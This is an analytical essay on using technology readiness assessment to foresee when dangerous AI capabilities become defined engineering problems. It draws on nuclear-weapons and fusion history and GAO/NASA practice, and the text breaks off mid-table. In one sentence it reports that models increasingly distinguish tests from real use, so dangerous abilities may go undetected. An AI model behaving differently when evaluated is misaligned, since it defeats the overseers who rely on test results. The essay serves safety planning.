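# Recognizing when dangerous AI capabilities become a defined engineering problem

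## The question and the background it needs

Technology readiness assessment is a formal review in which engineers judge how mature a technology is before an organization commits money to building on it. The US Department of Defense and NASA have used it widely since the 1990s, usually with a nine-step scale that runs from a principle on paper to a system proven in operation. People who plan for AI risks have a related need to know when a dangerous capability, such as breaking into computer networks unaided, stops being open research, where nobody knows how to reach the goal, and becomes a defined engineering problem. At that point the goal is specified, the route is known, and the remaining uncertainty is mainly about cost, time and tuning. A competent team can then schedule the work, and planners can in principle estimate when the capability will arrive. Whether readiness scoring can detect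 that point is an open question.

The answer matters because safeguards are slow to build. In September 2023, the AI company Anthropic first described the protections it would want around a model that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It switched those protections on 20 months later, in May 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). Other safeguards are not yet achievable. Securing a model against the world's most capable hacking institutions is "currently not possible", according to a report by the research organization RAND that Anthropic cites. A warning therefore helps only if its lead time, the interval between the warning and the arrival of the capability, is longer than the time needed to respond.

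A small example shows how the arithmetic works. Suppose planners decide that AI systems become dangerous once they can finish hacking tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tracks this kind of "time horizon": the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, here 80%. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, researchers put the horizon of the best models at roughly 2 hours under a tight limit on computing. They had earlier estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months. The lead time is then

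lead time = doubling time × log₂(dangerous level ÷ present level) = 4.7 × log₂(16 ÷ 2) ≈ 14 months.

If the safeguards take 20 months, as Anthropic's did, they come six months too late. To have the full 20 months, planners would have had to start when the horizon was about 50 minutes. The 16-hour line is invented, and 20 months is how long one company took, so faster work may be possible. The doubling time is also uncertain. In May 2026 AISI reported that two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had significantly outperformed the trend, but it could not tell whether this was an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. With a doubling time of three months, the same warning would give nine months' notice.

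### Frontier models and where their abilities come from

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write an essay, fix a program or plan a laboratory procedure. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes how developers build such a model in stages.

In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other material through a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units until the network captures patterns in the material. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and it gives the model broad knowledge without fitting it to any particular job. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterward, the model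 attempts tasks, and the training process rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. Rewards are easiest to supply where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, where models have also advanced quickly. Developers have used the same method to train models to work through a problem in written steps before answering.

Tools give a model new abilities without changing the model itself. Developers connect the model to a web browser, a memory store or a computer's command line, and add software, called scaffolding, that lets it plan, act and continue from the result. A model equipped this way is an AI agent. For example, a model that could otherwise only describe a network attack can attempt one if it has a command line.

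Bengio and colleagues found that recent gains in AI capabilities have come increasingly from work done after pre-training and from extra computing when models are used. This makes dangerous capabilities harder to watch for. A large pre-training run occupies many chips for months, whereas better scaffolding can improve a model that is already in use.

### What a test score does and does not establish

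A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind evaluates dangerous capabilities. Evaluators assemble tasks that stand in for the harmful activity, try to get the model to score highly on them, and identify the score that corresponds to the level of ability at which misuse could occur. Developers typically use a low score to argue that the model lacks the ability and so needs no safeguards.

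That argument depends on how hard the evaluators tried to get the model's best performance on a test, through prompts, tools or further training. This effort is called elicitation. A model that succeeds has the ability, but one that fails may either lack it or have been given a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too little computing power. A score is therefore a lower bound on what the model could have done in that test.

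AISI measured how loose the bound can be by varying the number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) that an agent could use on each task. Agents solved around 8% of the tasks in its suite of narrow hacking challenges only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more. No model completed a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million. Long tasks need the most tokens, so agents fail the hardest tasks first when the budget is tight. For the best models, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

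If the earlier example used 14 hours, the 16-hour line would be only a fifth of a doubling away. Even at the slower rate of 4.7 months per doubling, the lead time would fall from 14 months to less than one. Only the testing budget would have changed, while the models and the danger line stayed the same. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluators report capability as a function of the computing used, instead of as a single number. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives another reason for caution, which is that other actors may put significantly more effort into drawing out a capability than the company puts into assessing it.

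More computing does not always improve performance. On HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, AISI saw every model's score level off within its usual computing budget. A lower bound on test performance is also not a lower bound on harm. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which systems do well in controlled tests but worse in real conditions. A hacking score can understate what a model would achieve in the same test with better support, yet overstate what it would achieve against an alert defender.

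*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) identifies three risk categories that the main frontier companies track, each of which provides an example of a dangerous capability. Cyber intrusion means breaking into computer networks, with little or no human guidance in the most serious cases. Biological misuse means helping someone develop or produce a biological weapon. Automated AI research means AI systems design, run and interpret AI experiments with little human help. It has no single victim or method of attack, but it could worsen the other risks, and it could shorten every lead time by speeding up AI development.

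### Why the costly error changes sides

Readiness assessment developed as a safeguard against optimism about immature technologies. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs for Congress. Its 1999 report *Best Practices* described product managers who faced inflexible performance requirements and had little choice but to accept immature technologies and hope they would mature. GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) still traced cost growth and delay in many programs to overly optimistic assumptions about maturing a technology. Readiness assessment counters this optimism by requiring a demonstration before any major commitment. A defense program manager treats a technology as immature until someone shows otherwise, and the error to avoid is a score that is too high.

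A safety planner who scores an AI capability too high prepares early and may waste money, while one who scores it too low discovers the danger only after it has arrived. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for RAND, that being caught unprepared by a dangerous capability is substantially worse than building the means to test for it too soon.

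A program manager and a safety planner should act at different probabilities that a technology is mature. If *p* is that probability, *A* is the loss from acting when the technology is not mature, and *B* is the loss from failing to act when it is, then acting is better when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*A*, or equivalently when *p* > *A* ÷ (*A* + *B*). If acting too soon is nine times as bad as waiting too long, the manager should wait until the probability passes 90%. If waiting too long is nine times as bad, the planner should act once it passes 10%. At 40%, the planner should already be acting while the manager waits. A planner who adopts the scale along with the habit of scoring low when in doubt will therefore get warnings late.

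False alarms also do harm. Sarma and colleagues point out that premature rules can favor large incumbents over start-ups and hinder defensive uses of AI, and that the argument that missing a danger is worse than a false alarm can justify almost any amount of precaution. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of when to act an "evidence dilemma" because early action may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. How probable the danger must be before acting therefore depends on the measure. A weak signal can justify a testing laboratory, which is useful even if the danger comes late, but a ban on releasing a class of models needs a stronger signal.

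The incentives may also be reversed. A contractor who wants a program to go ahead benefits from a high readiness score, while an AI developer has a reason to prefer a low one if its own policy requires expensive safeguards above a certain level.

### Four premises

The case for using readiness assessment as a warning system rests on four premises:

1. A distinct transition from research to engineering exists.
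2. It leaves observable evidence before the capability arrives.
3. Assessors can read that evidence reliably.
4. The reading leaves time to act.

All four have to hold, because a planner can't use a sharp transition that leaves no trace or a clear sign that comes only a week ahead.

Defense practice assumes that the transition occurs. GAO places it at the sixth of nine readiness levels, where developers have demonstrated a system under realistic test conditions. Beyond that level, progress depends on standard systems engineering rather than investment in science. AI may have no such transition. A dangerous capability such as network intrusion could emerge from general training without any team having treated it as a separate problem. Or researchers could learn how to build a capability so gradually that any dividing line would be arbitrary. A smooth rise in test scores would not show that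 the transition was gradual, because the transition is a change in what researchers know about how to reach the goal, and that knowledge can change suddenly while scores rise slowly.

Researchers can name some of the evidence in advance. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* draws on interviews with experts about what stood between the models of the time and systems able to automate most intellectual work. It lists eight limitations and signs that each was being overcome, such as an AI system winning an essay prize that cannot be graded automatically. Shah and colleagues also expect no large jumps in general ability as long as computing and research effort grow gradually, but *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) warns that capabilities can emerge abruptly. A dangerous capability that was absent from one model and usable in the next would undermine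 the second premise if the earlier record contained no sign of it, even in hindsight.

Reliable reading means that competent assessors who see the same evidence reach about the same score, and that the score bears on what happens next. Lasting disagreement would suggest that the reading is unreliable. Anthropic reports something close to this inside a single company, a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. Such results no longer strongly support the claim that the risk is low, but they do not establish that it is high. Outsiders have even less to go on because, as Anterola and colleagues note, companies often rely on internal tests that third parties cannot check. Bengio and colleagues also found that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected.

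Google tries to build time into its procedures by setting "alert thresholds" meant to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. It may also test more often or move the thresholds if progress speeds up. This fails if capabilities regularly arrive faster than institutions can respond. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to settle what its models add to biological risk, and found that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that automated research will leave very little calendar time to notice and react to problems. Some of the delay lies with governments, which need to settle who will act, and with what authority and resources, well before a threshold is crossed. Sarma and colleagues warn that on the shortest credible timelines many preparations may not be ready in time. A readiness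 score records what developers have demonstrated so far, so it does not by itself show how long the rest will take.

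## What makes a problem a defined engineering problem

To check whether a transition from research to engineering exists, planners need a definition strict enough to exclude some cases. A dangerous capability is a defined engineering problem, for a particular team at a particular date, if it passes five tests:

1. The goal is specified, so that competent observers would agree on whether the team had succeeded.
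2. Each step rests on a principle that someone has already demonstrated, in conditions close to those the plan requires.
3. The remaining unknowns are quantities that the team can bound, and the plan still works at the bad end of each range.
4. Added money and people buy progress at a roughly known rate.
5. Independent, competent teams would draw up similar plans.

Building a long road bridge is usually a defined engineering problem. The engineers may not know whether it will take 40,000 or 60,000 tons of steel, but they can budget for 60,000. If they did not know whether any material could carry the span, no budget would help them.

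The money test depends on how much of the work people can divide. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, call this a problem's "surface area". Their paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people in every cognitive domain, and about how anyone could tell that a crash program would succeed in building it. They call the period when it would a "runway". Suppose a share *s* of the work has to proceed in sequence and *k* teams divide the rest. The project then takes

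*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *k*

of the time that one team would need. If a tenth of a ten-year job is sequential, ten teams finish in about two years. If four-fifths is sequential, they need more than eight. A chain of theoretical discoveries belongs to the sequential share, and so does any experiment that takes years to give a result.

A well-funded project can also try several approaches to the same obstacle. If three independent methods each have a 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. A "known route" may therefore be a set of uncertain alternatives, as long as they do not share a hidden weakness.

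The agreement test is needed because one team can be confident and wrong. From 1983 to 1993, the US defense research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative, which pursued what Levin and Maas say we would now call AGI. They think DARPA wrongly believed it was on the runway. Outsiders can rarely compare secret plans, so Levin and Maas suggest watching what well-informed organizations do. For example, a laboratory that suddenly seeks far more money may have found a way to use it. In 2020, they took the absence of multibillion-dollar annual budgets at AI laboratories as a sign that the runway had not begun. AI companies now spend far more than that, but this is weak evidence that the runway has begun, because investors can also profit from models that fall well short of AGI.

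### Why the boundary is blurred

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, doubted that anyone could draw a sharp line between well structured and ill structured problems. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) lists the conditions that people had proposed for a well structured problem. There must be a definite criterion for testing a solution. The solver must be able to represent the starting point, the goal, every state in between, and the moves between them. If the problem involves acting on the physical world, the representation must correctly predict what each action will do. All of this must require only a practical amount of computing and search.

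Hardly any real problem meets these conditions in full. Chess seems to, because the rules define a best move, but no player can calculate far enough to find it. Players instead roughly estimate how good each position is, and revise their plans when the opponent does something unexpected. Simon wrote that choosing one move is a well-structured problem "in the small", while the whole game is ill structured "in the large".

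A problem can be well structured for one solver and ill structured for another, because what is practicable to compute depends on the solver. The definition above names a team for this reason. A laboratory with unpublished methods may be carrying out a plan while everyone else is still doing open research, and an assessor who sees only published work would score the problem too low. A more powerful solver can also change a problem's status before anyone learns anything new about the problem.

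A plan can fail even when every component passes its tests, because the components may not fit together. Simon quoted a description of how the British Admiralty designed a battleship in the early twentieth century. Senior officers set the speed, range, guns and armor, and specialists then worked on the engines, torpedoes, signals and other parts. Each group had a fairly well-structured task, but the groups usually found late in the process that their requirements conflicted, and about fourteen departments had to agree on compromises. Fitting the components together is therefore a separate step that also needs a demonstrated principle.

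Simon wanted to show that ill-structured problems require no special kind of thinking, and he concluded that there is "no real boundary" between them and well-structured problems. That rules out a natural line between research and engineering, but it leaves open how quickly a problem can go from ill-structured to well-structured. Planners could use a fast change even without knowing exactly where it began.

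Walter Vincenti made a similar distinction for engineering in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*. He separated "normal" from "radical" design, drawing on the historian Edward Constant's work on the turbojet. Before the jet, the designer of an ordinary aircraft engine took for granted that it would have pistons, run on gasoline and follow a four-stroke cycle. Even the arrangement of the cylinders was settled, and the work consisted of reducing weight and fuel consumption or raising power. The pioneers of the turbojet could assume almost nothing. In radical design, the designer largely doesn't know how the device should be arranged, or even how it works, and can't presume it will succeed. Vincenti also recognized that some cases fall in between and are hard to classify.

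A problem can be a defined engineering problem without the tradition of similar working devices that normal design draws on. It requires only that the principles behind each step have been demonstrated. The first atomic bomb had no predecessors, so it was a radical design in Vincenti's sense, but by the end of 1942 its builders had a plan they could finance and staff.

### Possible, demonstrated, mature, deployed, cheap

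People can know that a technology is possible long before anyone has a route to it, so knowing it is possible doesn't make it a defined engineering problem. The sun shows that fusion releases energy, and the human brain shows that matter can support general intelligence, but neither fact is enough for an engineer to know what to build.

A single demonstration can prove that something is possible without showing how to make it practical. On December 5, 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California obtained 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. This demonstrated a principle but did not provide a plan for a power station, since the lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid for one shot. Single successes by AI models also need careful interpretation. A model that succeeds at a task 2% of the time has an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts,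 so one success may reflect the number of attempts more than the model's ability.

Maturity usually comes later than a workable plan, because a mature technology has performed in something like its real setting. Deployment depends on whether someone wants the technology and is allowed to use it. A capability may be a defined engineering problem even if only a rich state can afford it. The Manhattan Project, the US program that built the first atomic bombs, cost $2 billion, or about $30 billion in 2019 money, according to Martin and Halina's *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*. For safety planners, a capability's price mainly affects how many actors could pursue it.

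A dangerous capability that emerges from general training was never a defined engineering problem for the model's developer. It may quickly become one for everyone else, because competitors then know that the capability is achievable and roughly what kind of training produces it.

### Uranium and plutonium

The atomic bomb is the usual example of a research problem that became an engineering problem, and the change took years. In 1932 the science was so immature that, by Levin and Maas's estimate, the United States could have spent 40% of its national income on military uses of nuclear physics and probably still had no bomb by 1935. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and patented the idea in 1936 (Bain Capital Ventures, *The Most Valuable Takeaways for AI From the Manhattan Project*), but he did not yet know of an element that would sustain one.

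In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Within weeks Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split. By the spring of 1939 groups in Paris and New York had shown that each split released further neutrons, which a chain reaction needs. The goal was now clear and part of the physics was known. But Niels Bohr argued that only a rare form of uranium split readily. He doubted that anyone could separate enough of it, and nobody had yet worked out how much was needed.

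In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Birmingham, wrote a memorandum to the British government on how much uranium-235, the rare form of uranium, a bomb would need. Earlier estimates for ordinary uranium had run to tons, but they estimated an amount small enough for an aircraft to carry. Their figure was far too low, but an aircraft could also carry the true amount, so the error did not change their conclusion.

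The British government set up a committee, code-named MAUD, to examine the idea. In July 1941 the committee reported that an atomic bomb was feasible, that the material for the first could be ready by the end of 1943, and that a plant to produce it would cost about £5 million. The first test came in July 1945. The American program cost around a hundred times the committee's figure at the wartime exchange rate, although it paid for much more than one plant. The committee was right that the bomb could be built, and its date was about a year and a half too early. Its cost estimate was of little use, and by the strict wording of the tests it had not yet bounded the cost.

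On December 2, 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction in a reactor. The result removed the main doubt about producing plutonium, an artificial element that could be used in a bomb instead of uranium. By then the United States was also financing several methods of separating uranium isotopes, because the project's managers could not tell which would work best.

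Competent teams still disagreed. Early in 1942 German army officials judged that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and gave up control of the project. Martin and Halina note that Germany was nowhere near a working weapon when the war ended. An observer who compared British and German plans in 1942 would have concluded that the route to a bomb was still in doubt. Agreement between teams is good evidence that the route is known, but they may disagree only because one of them has made a mistake.

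The plan for plutonium then failed. Physicists had measured its properties on tiny samples made in a particle accelerator. In the spring of 1944, Emilio Segrè's group at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, tested the first plutonium from a reactor and found that its nuclei split spontaneously far more often than those in the earlier samples. The simple way of assembling the weapon would not work with this plutonium, so the laboratory abandoned that method in July. In August it reorganized around a harder one that a smaller group had been studying, with no assurance of success. The uranium bomb was unaffected. Its designers were confident enough that the United States used it in August 1945 without a full test, while the plutonium bomb had needed one three weeks earlier.

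Martin and Halina write that the Manhattan Project needed very little new nuclear physics. That is broadly fair, but a single new measurement reopened a problem that had looked settled. The earlier measurements were correct for the samples tested, which differed from the material the factories would produce. The definition therefore requires a demonstration under conditions close to the planned ones.

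### The hydrogen bomb and fusion power

The hydrogen bomb remained an open research problem for a decade, even though the goal was clear throughout. In 1941 Fermi suggested to Edward Teller that a fission explosion might ignite a much larger fusion one. Teller and others worked on a design through the 1940s. In January 1950 President Truman announced that the work would continue, and the program soon had urgency, money and some of the best physicists in the country. Later that year, calculations by Stanislaw Ulam, Cornelius Everett and Fermi indicated that the design would probably fail.

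Early in 1951 Ulam and Teller thought of a different arrangement and described it in a joint report that March. By June the government's scientific advisers had accepted it. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had opposed the earlier program, later described the new one as "technically so sweet" that nobody could argue against it. The United States tested a device on November 1, 1952, about 20 months after the report.

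In 1951, physicists came to understand the problem differently. Simon described the same kind of change in mathematics, where a theorem that is far too laborious to prove in its original terms may become easy once the solver draws on knowledge from elsewhere. The program's budget and staffing already looked like those of a serious engineering effort in 1950, a year before there was a workable plan. Once the physicists had the idea, the time left was short, about as long as Anthropic needed for its biological safeguards.

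Fusion power has had neither kind of breakthrough. Physicists have understood the basic reaction for decades, and since the 1950s they have known roughly how hot and dense the fuel must be, and how long it must stay confined, to release more energy than it absorbs. Yet schedules keep slipping. The members of ITER, an international experimental reactor in France, signed their agreement in 2006 and expected first operation in 2016. In 2024 the project postponed the start of research operations to 2034 and full fuel experiments to 2039. Levin and Maas cite a projected average cost of nearly $2 billion a year over 12 years of construction.

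The difficulty is in getting from the reaction to a power station. A commercial plant has to keep its fuel stable for long periods, breed one of its fuel components, and survive years of neutron bombardment. Engineers have tested parts of this but never the whole combination, and a failure may take years to appear. Competent teams also have not yet converged on a plan. Some fusion companies confine the fuel with magnets, while others compress it with lasers.

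Scored in hindsight, the cases look like this:

| Case and date | Goal specified | Principles demonstrated | Unknowns bounded | Money buys progress | Teams agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium bomb, early 1939 | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Uranium bomb, end of 1942 | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Partly |
| Plutonium bomb, August 1944 | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Unclear |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1950 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
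| Hydrogen bomb, late 1951 | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | Mostly |
| Fusion power, 2024 | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |

Every case in the table scores the same on having a clear goal, so a clear goal is a poor sign that work on a problem can now be planned. The cases differ most clearly in whether their unknowns were bounded. The scores are judgments, and an assessor in 1943 would probably have scored the plutonium bomb much better than it turned out to deserve.

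### The comparison with AI

In February 2025 Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND argued that AI was at a different stage from the atomic bomb after the discovery of fission. Physicists then had a clear technical pathway to a weapon, they wrote, while researchers pursuing AGI had no equivalent. *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, their later essay introducing RAND's work on the subject, described the threshold to AGI as "unknown, potentially unknowable". If nobody can say where the threshold lies, the problem fails even the goal test, which every case in the table passes.

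Martin, a historian of science, and Halina, a philosopher, had made a similar argument in 2019. They argued that everyone at the first atomic test knew the project had succeeded, whereas researchers do not agree on how they would recognize AGI. Martin and Halina added that scientists did not understand the principles of intelligence, so a crash program to build AGI would be a far riskier investment than the bomb had been.

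The historical half of the argument is oversimplified. The discovery of fission in 1938 gave physicists a reason to look for a pathway, but not yet a clear one, and Bohr's doubts were reasonable until Frisch and Peierls did their calculation. Bain Capital Ventures writes that technology development "only looks obvious in retrospect". If AI researchers in early 2025 resembled physicists in early 1939, the absence of a clear pathway would have been weak evidence of how soon one might appear.

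For AI, the answer depends on what "pathway" means. In 2020, Levin and Maas considered one possibility in which the theoretical breakthroughs had already happened and developers could reach AGI by adding computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). The remaining problems would be ones that a large number of well-paid computer scientists could be expected to solve, and the main unknown would be how much more of everything was needed. Developers might be on such a path without being able to confirm it, because they know that larger training runs have produced better models but don't know why, or how long the pattern will continue. This pattern can count as a demonstrated principle within the range where people have tested it, but beyond that range it is a hypothesis. How well it predicts new results has to be tested separately.

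The argument also applies to AGI more than to the capabilities that safety planners watch. Martin and Halina accept that success is usually unambiguous for AI built for a particular task. Even Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, moved from AGI in general to fairly specific abilities. One was doing the work of a million programmers as good as the top 1% of people. Another was finding and exploiting weaknesses so well that a first cyberattack would disable the victim's means of striking back. Evaluators can write tests for large parts of both. A dangerous capability could therefore become a defined engineering problem while the route to AGI remained unclear, and a judgment about AGI from February 2025 cannot settle whether any of these capabilities has become one by December 2026.

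Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew a different lesson from the same history in *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He recalled that other scientists dismissed Szilard's warnings, but that many of them later changed their minds. He expected a similar consensus about AGI to form as models improved. He may be right, but opinion is a late signal, since the case for a bomb was already strong in 1940, when most governments had not yet heard of it.

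It also helps to distinguish uncertainty about how to build a capability from uncertainty about its consequences. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI interviewed senior national security leaders and reported deep technical uncertainty, with AI's future characteristics unclear enough to support incompatible views of international security. The builders of the atomic bomb also disagreed about how it would affect world politics, but their engineering work went ahead.

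*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and lists critics' usual objections to making such comparisons at all. For example, AI is a general-purpose technology while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of arms, and AI development is digital and hard to detect. Hatz found that the comparison can be useful even where the two differ, because it can show that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. These differences matter here because building a bomb required uranium plants and reactors that served little other purpose in wartime, so the work itself indicated the goal. A training run for a general model may lead to a dangerous capability without looking any different from one that does not.

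### A moment, a period, or several of each

These cases support the first premise only in a modified form. For the hydrogen bomb, the transition took about three months, from the March 1951 report to the advisers' agreement in June. For the uranium bomb, it took nearly four years, and different tests were passed at different times, so 1940, 1941 or 1942 could each be defended as the date. Fusion power shows that a problem can also remain partway through the transition for decades, with more structure than open research but too little for a dependable schedule.

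The transition also happens separately for each component. Vincenti's *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* distinguishes several levels of design, from defining the whole project down to narrow problems such as the shape of a wing. Work at some levels may be routine while work at another is open research. If a plan has ten essential components, and each independently has a 95% chance of resting on sound principles, the chance that all ten do is only about 60%. One unsolved component keeps the whole problem from being defined, so solving it can complete the transition at once if the others are ready.

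A problem can stop being a defined engineering problem, as happened with plutonium in 1944. DARPA's program in the 1980s was different because, according to Levin and Maas, its problem had never been ready for engineering. An assessor at the time might have struggled to tell the two cases apart, since both looked like well-funded plans that ran into trouble. An assessor who mistakes an unready problem for a ready one should apply the tests more strictly. Because a ready problem can also stop being ready, even a careful score must carry a date and be open to revision.

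A dangerous capability might also have no such transition. Levin and Maas describe a case in which one last theoretical discovery, cheap to apply, suddenly activates abilities in existing systems. More funding would not have produced much progress before the discovery, and almost nothing would be left to plan after it. They consider this unlikely for AGI because large-scale engineering completed all the closest precedents, such as the Manhattan Project, the Apollo program and the Human Genome Project. But these are all famous large projects, so they are not evidence that large-scale engineering is usually needed. A list of inventions that needed only one cheap idea would support the opposite conclusion. The possibility deserves more weight for AI than they gave it, because a new training method or a better set of tools can reach models already in use within days.

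## How technology readiness levels work

A technology readiness level (TRL) is a score from 1 to 9 that records what developers have shown a technology can do and how realistic the conditions were. A NASA researcher devised the original seven-level scale in 1974, but according to GAO nobody formally defined the levels until 1989. *Technology readiness levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015) traces the scale to researchers and mission planners having different ideas of what proved a technology ready. In 1995 John Mankins of NASA published a nine-level version with the first detailed description of each level.

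The scale then spread through government procurement. GAO recommended wider use in 1999, and the Pentagon endorsed the levels in 2001, according to the Department of Defense's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023). The European Space Agency issued a handbook in 2008, and the European Commission's Horizon 2020 research program used the levels to help decide which projects were eligible for funding. The international standard, ISO 16290 (*Space systems*, 2013), applies mainly to space hardware.

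The 2013 text of the standard is still in force. ISO has confirmed it without revision, though the British standards body lists it as under review. The Pentagon issued a new edition of its guidebook in February 2025, and the *TMaF Quick Start Packet* (2026) from MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, still linked to that edition in June 2026. The Department of Defense's *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025) announced a separate scale for judging whether a technology is ready for the people who will use it, and MITRE lists another, for software, as coming soon.

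An AI model is software, and the levels fit software less well than hardware. Beauchamp and Frerking (2023) report in *Technology Readiness Assessments using NASA's Best Practices Guide* that NASA removed software from its guide because its software levels were not standard among software engineers. GAO's experts thought assessors could judge software inside a machine by testing the machine, but would have nothing physical to observe with standalone software. The Pentagon has kept a software version of the nine levels.

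### The nine levels

As a technology moves up the scale, developers test more complete versions of it under more realistic conditions. ISO calls each version a "model" (unrelated to AI models), meaning any physical or abstract representation of the device, used for calculations or tests. The crudest physical model is a breadboard, whose parts may lie flat on a laboratory table because only its function matters. A brassboard has roughly the right shape. A prototype represents the final design, and its developers understand how the results will carry over to the full-scale product.

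A laboratory environment is a controlled setting where developers show that the principle works, regardless of the conditions of eventual use. The operational environment is where the product will be used, such as the surface of Mars. The relevant environment falls between these two, and GAO defines it as a test setting that simulates the most important and most stressing aspects of real use. For a space telescope's detector, it might be a cold vacuum chamber with a source of radiation. Assessors can misjudge which stresses matter, much as physicists drew the wrong conclusions from the early plutonium samples.

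Beauchamp and Frerking follow one system, terrain relative navigation, through all nine levels. It lets a spacecraft descending to Mars work out its position by matching camera images to pictures taken from orbit.

1. Basic principles observed. Published research identifies the science behind the idea. In 1989 a NASA mission study explored ways to land at a precise spot on Mars.
2. Concept formulated. Developers describe an application and analyze it, although it may still be speculative. Engineers set out the concept of terrain relative navigation, and the performance it should have, in 2004.
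3. Proof of concept. Developers show by analysis and experiment that the critical function works. In 2005 they matched features in images from a descent to features in images from orbit.
4. Components validated in a laboratory. The basic parts work together in a rough form. In 2007 the team ran its software on data from a rocket flight that imitated a Mars landing, and the results agreed with predictions.
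5. Components validated in a relevant environment. Developers add realistic supporting parts and record how the test conditions differ from real use. By 2013 the system ran in real time on prototype computing hardware. Engineers tested it at short range in a laboratory and scaled the results to Mars distances.
6. Prototype demonstrated in a relevant environment. The prototype is close to the final configuration. In 2015 it worked aboard a crewed helicopter over a wide variety of terrain.
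7. Prototype demonstrated in the operational environment. Also in 2015, engineers connected the prototype to a rocket that takes off and lands vertically, and it made two precise landings.
8. Actual system completed and qualified. The final version passes its tests under the expected conditions. The Mars system did so in 2020.
9. Actual system proven in operation. A NASA rover landed on Mars with the system's help in 2021.

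The level 7 score looks generous. Beauchamp and Frerking define the operational environment of space equipment as space or the planet in question, but the rocket flew on Earth. Another assessor could reasonably have kept the system at level 6 until it reached Mars. Even with written definitions and a well-documented case, the score depended partly on judgment.

### The five steps of an assessment

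GAO divides a readiness assessment into five steps, beginning with a plan and a team. The plan states who will use the results, which definitions apply, how much evidence is enough, and how the team will handle disagreement. GAO generally recommends a team of three to five experts. For major decisions, they should come from outside the program to avoid bias.

The next step is to choose the critical technologies. A technology is critical if the system needs it to meet its requirements within the planned cost and schedule, and it is either new or used in a new way. The program manager usually drafts the list from a chart that divides the product into smaller and smaller parts, and the team checks the list. For each part, they ask whether anything about it is new and whether a poor understanding of it could affect cost, schedule or performance.

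Familiar technologies are easy to leave off the list of technologies to assess. The Mars landing system used an off-the-shelf camera in its 2013 tests, for example, but a camera that works well on Earth may need to be reassessed before it goes to Mars. If the list omits a risky technology, nobody scores it and the whole program looks more mature than it is. But if the list is too long, the program spreads its money too thinly.

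In the third step, the team scores each critical technology. It first agrees with the program manager on what evidence each level requires. It then examines the test reports, checks that the test article and conditions were suitable, and looks for enough consistent repetitions to make the result statistically significant. If the evidence is weak, the team can ask for more or decline to give a score.

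The team then writes a report that gives the evidence for each score. Managers check the facts and respond in writing. Anyone who disagrees with a score has to give evidence, and the report includes the objection.

In the last step, managers use the findings. If a technology scores too low, they can switch to a backup, relax the requirements, or write a plan to mature it and revise the budget and schedule. GAO considers it unacceptable to discover that a technology is immature and then assume it will mature on time.

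Experts told GAO that a score stays valid for one to six months, depending on how quickly the technology changes, so an annual assessment would be out of date for at least half the year. This is a serious limitation for AI because new models quickly replace those under study.

NASA's procedure also has five steps, but it starts by stating how the technology must perform and under what conditions. A readiness level only makes sense relative to these requirements, since a device that is ready for Earth orbit may not be ready for the surface of Mars. Similarly, an AI agent that can break into an undefended network may fail against a defended one, so an assessor would have to score these as separate capabilities.

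### Decision gates and the weakest part

Organizations use the levels to control spending. At a decision gate, officials review a program before it enters its next and usually more expensive phase. Olechowski and colleagues describe how the Pentagon matched the scale to its three main gates:

| Gate | What begins after it | Expected level |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone A | Technology development | 4 |
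| Milestone B | System development | 6 |
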